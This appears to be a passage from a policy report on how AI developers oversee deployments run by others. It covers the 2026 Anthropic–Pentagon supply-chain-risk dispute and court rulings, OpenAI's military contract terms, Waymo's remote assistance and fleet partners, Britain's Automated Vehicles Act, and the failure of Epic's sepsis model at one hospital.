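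On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

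Anthropic refused, and its chief executive gave two reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). First, a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance. Current law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. Second, today's models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be necessary. Amodei also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

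On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its agreement with the department.

The department's first argument is about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. He also argued that the company could alter or disable Claude during a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that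 a supplier that can withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

The department later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already installed. The worry about the next model is more reasonable, because a developer decides during training what its model will refuse to do. But the department's own tests give it a chance to reject a version that refuses legitimate work.

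Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The department, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because the contract talks had failed |
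| What makes a supplier a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert the system | The supplier could manipulate the product, whatever its motive |

The appeals court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

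Henderson's distinction between open refusal and sabotage matters to any developer that wants to enforce its terms. A supplier that openly refuses certain work gives the customer a chance to go elsewhere, whereas a saboteur conceals the problem. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company could now become a supply chain risk by warning that it will cut off a government that doesn't pay its bills. If so, a developer could be excluded because it has the power to suspend a government site.

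On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

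On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. His account of the terms is broader than the two restrictions in the California court's record. Anthropic had gone public valued at almost $2 trillion, so the ban had evidently not ruined the company, though a court had blocked part of the ban in March.

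### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on February 28, the day after the ban. Like Anthropic's, it limits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it adds a limit on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argues that cloud-only hosting, its safeguards and its cleared staff make these limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It also says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms.

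On March 2 the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government buys. This addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI probably had unusual bargaining power that week, because the department had just expelled the supplier it relied on.

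In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in criticising a rival, but the published terms do leave several doubts about verification. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how many of the department's conversations its staff can read, or what happens if they object to one. A classifier may process a request to match two lists of names with no information about whose names they are or how the government got them. Cloud hosting makes it harder to put a model inside a weapon, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them over a network.

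The contract's wording is also weaker than OpenAI's summary. It bars the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The passages OpenAI has published cite the current version of the department's weapons directive by date but refer to other policies only in general terms.

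OpenAI's right to terminate may be of limited use, because standard U.S. procurement terms usually require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. But the department can write agreements outside those terms, and OpenAI has not published its termination clause. OpenAI may never need to terminate if its classifiers block a forbidden use.

### When a threat to withdraw is credible

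A developer's threat to withdraw its model works only if the site believes the developer will do it and would lose more without the model than by complying. The pharmacy needed an extra incentive of $5,000 a year to keep checking doses. If the developer has a 50% chance of discovering a skipped check, and the pharmacy sees a 50% chance of then being cut off, losing the model must cost the pharmacy at least $20,000. If the pharmacy can switch to a rival model for $4,000, the threat fails even when discovery and punishment are certain.

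The department depended on Claude far more than FoloToy depended on GPT-4o. In March, its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products that supported operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Scientific American explains that technicians must remove each connection separately and that a replacement must pass strict security reviews. By September 10, more than six months after the ban, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

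This dependence gave Anthropic surprisingly little power. It could not switch off the installed models, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. It also had a strong moral reason not to try, because suddenly losing the system during a war could endanger soldiers and civilians. Amodei promised to keep the models available for as long as the department needed them. Anthropic never threatened to withdraw them suddenly, and such a threat would not have been credible.

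Rival suppliers then weakened its position further. Michael called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake and said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Having several suppliers protects users if one of them leaves or fails, but it also gives a customer less reason to fear any one supplier's enforcement. If OpenAI threatens to terminate its contract, the department can turn to xAI.

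Anthropic kept more influence where it offered something few others had. While the ban was in dispute, agencies continued to discuss and use Mythos. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the U.S. public sector could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud. These teams must first pass Anthropic's verification programme, so even parts of the government accept the developer's conditions when they want the product enough.

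| Site | Cost to the site of losing the model | Harm to others from a sudden stop | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | Low, with rivals available within days | Very little | Yes, but easy to escape |
| Testing firm | High, if the developer is a major client | Delayed test results | Yes |
| Online pharmacy | Moderate | Some, unless staff can take over the questions | Yes, with a notice period |
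| Military using an installed copy | High at first, lower once it has other suppliers | Possibly severe | Hardly, except for new versions |

The last entry suggests that a developer can still enforce its terms on a closed network by withholding new models. The installed model keeps working, so nobody loses a tool in the middle of an operation, but the customer falls further behind with every release. For sites that people depend on, a developer could make this the normal penalty in its contracts and reserve a sudden stop for cases where the model itself is doing serious harm.

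### Whether contracts hold only the willing

A more general objection to enforcing safety through contracts is that they bind only the companies that agree to them. A company that dislikes a developer's terms can choose a less demanding supplier or download a model that anyone can run. The partners who remain are mostly those who would have behaved fairly well anyway, so on this view enforcement improves the developer's list of customers more than it improves safety.

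FoloToy's apparent move to Coze and the Pentagon's move to other suppliers both support the objection. But it assumes that every site is either willing or unwilling to comply. Many partners are busy or careless, as Irregular seems to have been, and will meet a requirement if someone sets it clearly and checks. A contract can improve practice at those sites, though it can do little about a determined customer with other suppliers to choose from.

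Developers could make evasion harder by adopting the same minimum terms. OpenAI asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, the department would have gained less by changing supplier. In January, the department tried to standardize looser terms instead, when Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use". Competition law may also limit an agreement among developers, and a supplier outside the group could still undercut its members by accepting looser terms.

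Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to first publish who can stop a system, then give outsiders that power by contract, and finally have a law that makes the arrangement last. A law would still bind the toy maker after it changed suppliers, and could require a testing firm to report a break-in regardless of its contract. It is less clear that a law would help when the government is the customer, because the government interprets the law first and a court may take years to correct it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Under such a law, Congress could decide which uses to forbid, and a supplier would no longer have to defend those limits alone in a contract negotiation.

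## Adapting oversight to robotaxi fleets and hospitals

Streets and hospital wards vary from place to place in ways that can determine whether an AI system is safe, whereas a sealed test network can be identical in any country. A robotaxi that drives well in Phoenix may handle a Toronto winter badly, and a model that predicts infections well at one hospital may miss most of them at another. The developer therefore needs evidence from each place, and much of it comes from people the developer doesn't employ.

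### Who looks after a robotaxi

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 U.S. cities by September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Waymo develops the driving system, but in many cities other companies look after the cars.

In Dallas, the car rental company Avis handles maintenance and runs the depots, while Waymo takes the bookings and remains responsible for how well the system drives, according to Auto Remarketing's *Avis-Waymo partnership to power autonomous ride-hailing service in Dallas*. In Nashville, Waymo gave cleaning and maintenance to Flexdrive, a subsidiary of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Fortune (2025) also listed Uber as Waymo's partner in Austin and Atlanta, and the fleet company Moove in Miami. Flexdrive's Nashville depot, which was under construction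 in April, will cover 80,000 square feet (Axios' *Lyft starts Nashville robotaxi hub for Waymo fleet* (2026)). Waymo has chosen Element Fleet Management for Toronto, where it plans to open in 2028, according to The News' *Google's Waymo to launch first Canadian robotaxi service in Toronto by 2028*.

A partner may subcontract the work. Kundu reports in *Waymo expands robotaxi operations to Dallas with help from Avis* that Uber maintains the fleets in Austin and Atlanta, but according to the trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech, a Spanish company called Avomo does. Both could be right if Uber hired Avomo. Waymo would then depend on mechanics who work for its partner's subcontractor, and would need inspection rights that cover them.

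| Job | Who does it | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, and changes to the software | Waymo | Whether the system can handle this city's roads, weather and signs |
| Cleaning, charging and repairs | A fleet partner, such as Avis in Dallas | Whether the sensors were clean and aligned when the car left |
| Advice when a car asks for it | Remote staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | How often the advice is wrong |
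| Collisions, police and towing | A Waymo response team in the United States | How soon someone took charge |
| Permission to use the roads | Regulators, such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Which roads and conditions the permission covers |

Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives an example of how a lapse at the depot can cause a crash. A self-driving lorry returns on a winter night with mud over a forward sensor and is due out again at 5 a.m. Somebody has to decide whether to wipe or recalibrate the sensor, and somebody needs the authority to keep the lorry off the road. If nobody checks the sensor and the lorry later fails to detect another vehicle, investigators will ask why it left the depot.

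A fleet partner that is paid only when its cars are on the road has a reason to send out a car that may be unsafe. The developer can rely less on the partner's judgement by having the car test itself. For example, each camera could photograph a marked board at the depot gate, and the car's software could keep it in the depot if the picture was blurred. The shift supervisor should still be able to hold back a car that passes, because a mechanic may notice a problem the test misses, such as a loose bracket.

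### What remote staff can do to a car

Waymo described how its remote staff work in a letter of February 17, 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. The staff do not watch the cars continuously. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and software routes the request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent may confirm that a passenger has left or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. The car usually resolves the ambiguity before the agent replies, and it can reject the advice, for instance because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path.

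Waymo's agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate a car in traffic. The closest thing to an exception is a tool that lets specially trained agents in the United States prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, if the driving system grants access. Zoox, which Amazon owns, told Markey that its staff can suggest a path but never drive. Both companies employ remote staff only in the United States.

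Waymo treats its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but the letter gives enough information to estimate it. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, and fewer vehicles per agent if some were parked. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but many cars may request help at once. Waymo said that when a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, a surge of requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. A developer should have enough agents for a bad day in one city, and limit the number of cars on the road when the queue grows. Zoox says it already limits its cars in this way.

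### The Senate's questions about staff abroad

At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines but could not say how many. Senator Markey, a Democrat, called this a safety issue, citing late information, unfamiliarity with American roads and weak cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). The concern was bipartisan, and a letter from the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate.

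In its February 17 letter answering Markey's written questions, Waymo said about half of its agents were in two cities in the Philippines. Those agents needed a Philippine driving licence, a clean record, good English and a drug test, and Waymo trained them in the road rules of the places they advised on. Vendors oversaw them, with direct supervision by Waymo. Only staff in the United States handled collisions and other complex emergencies.

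*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covered seven companies and found that only Waymo had remote staff overseas. It objected that the median one-way signal delay was 250 milliseconds for agents abroad, compared with 150 for those at home. But at 25 mph, a car travels only about a metre in that extra tenth of a second, compared with about 56 metres if the agent takes five seconds to answer. The age of the image by the time the agent answers therefore depends much more on the agent's response time than on the extra delay from working in Manila.

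The objection about licences is harder to dismiss, because rules about school buses or construction zones vary between countries. But they also vary between American states, so a Michigan licence doesn't prove that an agent knows the rules in Texas. Training and a test for each city would be better evidence than a foreign or American licence.

In the most worrying case in Markey's report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The report does not establish whether the agent was abroad, and the error may have had nothing to do with location. The case undermines the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it is less likely to catch a mistake about something it was already unsure of.

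Waymo could test whether location matters by giving both groups the same recorded scenes and comparing their errors. If one group was wrong 1% of the time and the other 2%, about 2,300 answers from each group would give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would cost little because Waymo already uses recorded events in training and checks samples of its agents' work for quality.

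In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance facilities and confirmed that its practices followed an industry code. A visit is better than a review of documents, but Waymo's letter mentions a visit to only one of the company's four facilities and gives no error rates. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff intervene, and Waymo said the figure would help competitors. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence. Markey's office said he would soon introduce a bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delay and reporting.

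### How California closed the freeways

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in all five areas where it sold them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault.

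Waymo said that the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It also says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than an average human driver over 220 million miles, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. This record and the DMV's judgement can both be right, because construction zones make up a tiny share of the miles, and a fleet that is much safer than human drivers on average can still be dangerous to a road crew. A developer should keep separate figures for each kind of road and hazard, especially as it expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations in new cities that they were not prepared for.

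Remote staff are a weak defence here because they respond only when a car requests help, and mistaking a construction zone for an open lane would not trigger a request. The DMV's response was well targeted, since it stopped the risky use and let city rides continue, but it was slow. The department said similar incidents had occurred on May 18, almost six months earlier.

### Two licences under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

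In the United States, Waymo and its partners mostly divide their duties by contract. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will assign some of these duties by law. Each self-driving vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity* responsible for how it drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to the law firm CMS's guide to the Act, also titled *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

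If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, the journey also needs a licensed *no-user-in-charge operator*, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* adds keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns to the operator's duties. In the muddy lorry case, the self-driving entity would be responsible for how the lorry drove, and the operator for letting it leave the depot.

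One company can hold both roles or two can split them (Mayer Brown, 2024), and the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* promises an integrated scheme for companies that do both. The British operator's job combines two jobs that Waymo separates in Dallas, where Avis runs the depot and Waymo arranges the remote staff. If they used the same arrangement in London, whichever company held the operator's licence would depend on the other for half of its legal duty, so it would need audit rights and reporting clauses much like those a developer needs with a testing firm.

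The Act's treatment of subcontractors is still unclear. Some respondents wanted the safety principles, which set the standard of driving, to cover suppliers and other third parties. In its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, the Department for Transport replied that other parts of the framework were a better place for many such suggestions. The rules for operators will therefore have to specify what a remote assistance vendor owes the licence holder.

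Most of the Act is not yet in operation. Permits for passenger services have been legally available since May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). The consultation on the safety principles closed on September 9, and Parliament must approve the final version. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. The full system, including authorisation, is due in the second half of 2027, according to CMS. A United Nations regulation that may take effect in early 2027 would also require manufacturers to run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service.

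London has a further local check, since Transport for London must consent to the government's permit for a driverless passenger service. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. The doubt is fair, and the government's draft principles partly reflect it, since they would require designers to consider the territory where a vehicle will drive. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026 but still has no permit and does not expect to start before 2027. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying passengers on September 3 with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). Supervised trips like these can supply the local evidence that the committee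 found missing.

### How a sepsis model failed at one hospital

Hospitals learned about local failure from a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built the system, which uses a model to calculate a patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers published a large test of it.

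*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of that test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured the model's *area under the curve*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had told its customers that the figure was between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

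At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find each case. The model did find 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before it uses the model. If so, local tuning was an assumption of use, and the figures Epic gave its customers depended on it. The test also covered only one hospital system. But Lyons and colleagues later studied nine hospitals in another network and found that the model was less accurate where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

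A model can perform worse at a new hospital for several reasons. Hospitals may define the start of sepsis differently or record blood tests at different times. The model may also use doctors' antibiotic orders to "predict" sepsis that they already suspect, which improves its score without helping anyone.

Even a model that recognises sick and healthy patients equally well everywhere gives worse alerts where the disease is rare. The share of alerts that are right is

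*PPV* = *Se* × *p* / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *Se* the share of them the model flags, and *Sp* the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone. At Michigan, *Se* was 33%, *Sp* was 83% and *p* was about 7%, which gives the 12% the researchers observed. At a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, fewer than 4% of the alerts would be right, and nurses would soon learn to ignore them.

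Epic released a revised model in 2022, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training helps with differences between hospitals, but not necessarily with the timing of warnings. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reexamined the original model at Michigan. The model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay. On predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection), when a warning would have been most valuable, it scored 0.53, little better than a coin toss.

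### How many hospitals check their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' responses to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from their health-record vendor. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to check. Independent hospitals with low margins were therefore more likely to rely on the vendor's figures.

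The next year's survey was more encouraging. The federal health technology office reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. About four in five of those hospitals said they evaluated it for accuracy, and about three in four for bias. These answers are self-reported, and a hospital could say yes after either a thorough check or a slight one.

Small hospitals have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely, and money alone won't solve this. If a hospital admitted 1,000 patients a year, 70 of them developed sepsis, and the model detected a third of those cases, the hospital could measure the detection rate only to within about 11 percentage points either way. To check whether the model worked as well for a minority that made up a tenth of its patients, it would have only seven cases, and the margin would be around 35 points. Michigan, with 2,552 cases, could measure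 the overall rate to within 2 points. Small hospitals could pool their results, ideally through a vendor or university that compares similar hospitals.

A hospital can also run the model silently before nurses receive any alerts, recording its scores and comparing them with the patients' outcomes. This takes some staff time but puts no patient at risk from a bad alert.

### What hospitals and vendors owe each other

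In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The two organisations ask hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, monitor tools after installation, report safety events and train staff. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. The organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

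Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested a tool, on which patients, and what risks it knows of. The hospital should also keep monitoring the tool and tell the vendor about errors. The advice on data includes a right for the hospital to audit how the vendor handles patients' records. This is the reverse of a developer inspecting a testing firm, and the vendor has no matching right to see whether nurses respond to the tool's alerts.

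From January 2025, a federal rule required suppliers of certified health record software to give users details of their predictive models, including the training data, any outside tests and how to monitor the results. That December, the health department proposed dropping the requirement, calling it a burden on suppliers. Since May 2025, a separate anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals themselves to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in tools that guide patients' care.

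Hospitals have to send much less information back to the vendor. If software that counts as a medical device may have caused a death, the hospital must tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within 10 working days. If it may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within the same period. But staff rarely recognize a missed sepsis warning as a device failure, because the patient was already ill and they may never learn that the model gave a low score. A contract could require data that is easier to supply, such as monthly counts of alerts, responses and missed cases, without names. Sponsors of clinical trials already use counts of this kind to compare hospitals.

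### Robotaxis and hospitals compared

| | Waymo's robotaxis | Prediction models in U.S. hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 14 cities | Thousands of hospitals |
| Developer's control | High: it runs the driving system and can withdraw a service everywhere | Low to moderate: the hospital often chooses the alert level and what staff do |
| How mistakes reach the developer | Vehicle logs and remote staff | Whatever the hospital measures and reports |
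| Public licence for local use | Depends on the state or country; California can close one type of road | Rare: the hospital usually decides |
| Who can test it independently | Mainly regulators and auditors the company admits | Any hospital with enough patients and analysts |

The robotaxi arrangement made correction faster in November 2026 because Waymo could see what its cars had done, a regulator could forbid one use without closing the business, and the company withdrew that use from every market. But after the Michigan test of the sepsis model, each hospital had to decide for itself whether to keep the alerts on. Having few sites also helps, since a developer can study 14 cities in far more depth than thousands of hospitals.

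Two sectors are too few to show which of these features matters most, and cars differ from hospital software in too many other ways. Licensing alone is evidently not enough, because under California's licensing system almost six months passed between the first known construction zone incidents and the ban. Licensing works better when the regulator receives the developer's records promptly and has staff who can interpret them.

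Hospitals allow more independent testing than robotaxi fleets do. The University of Michigan held the patients' records, so its researchers could compare Epic's scores with patients' outcomes and publish the result without Epic's permission. Nobody outside Waymo can do the same with the requests its cars send to remote agents. Waymo could let a university draw a random sample of requests from each city, check the agents' answers against the recordings, and publish the error rate without revealing how often the cars send requests.
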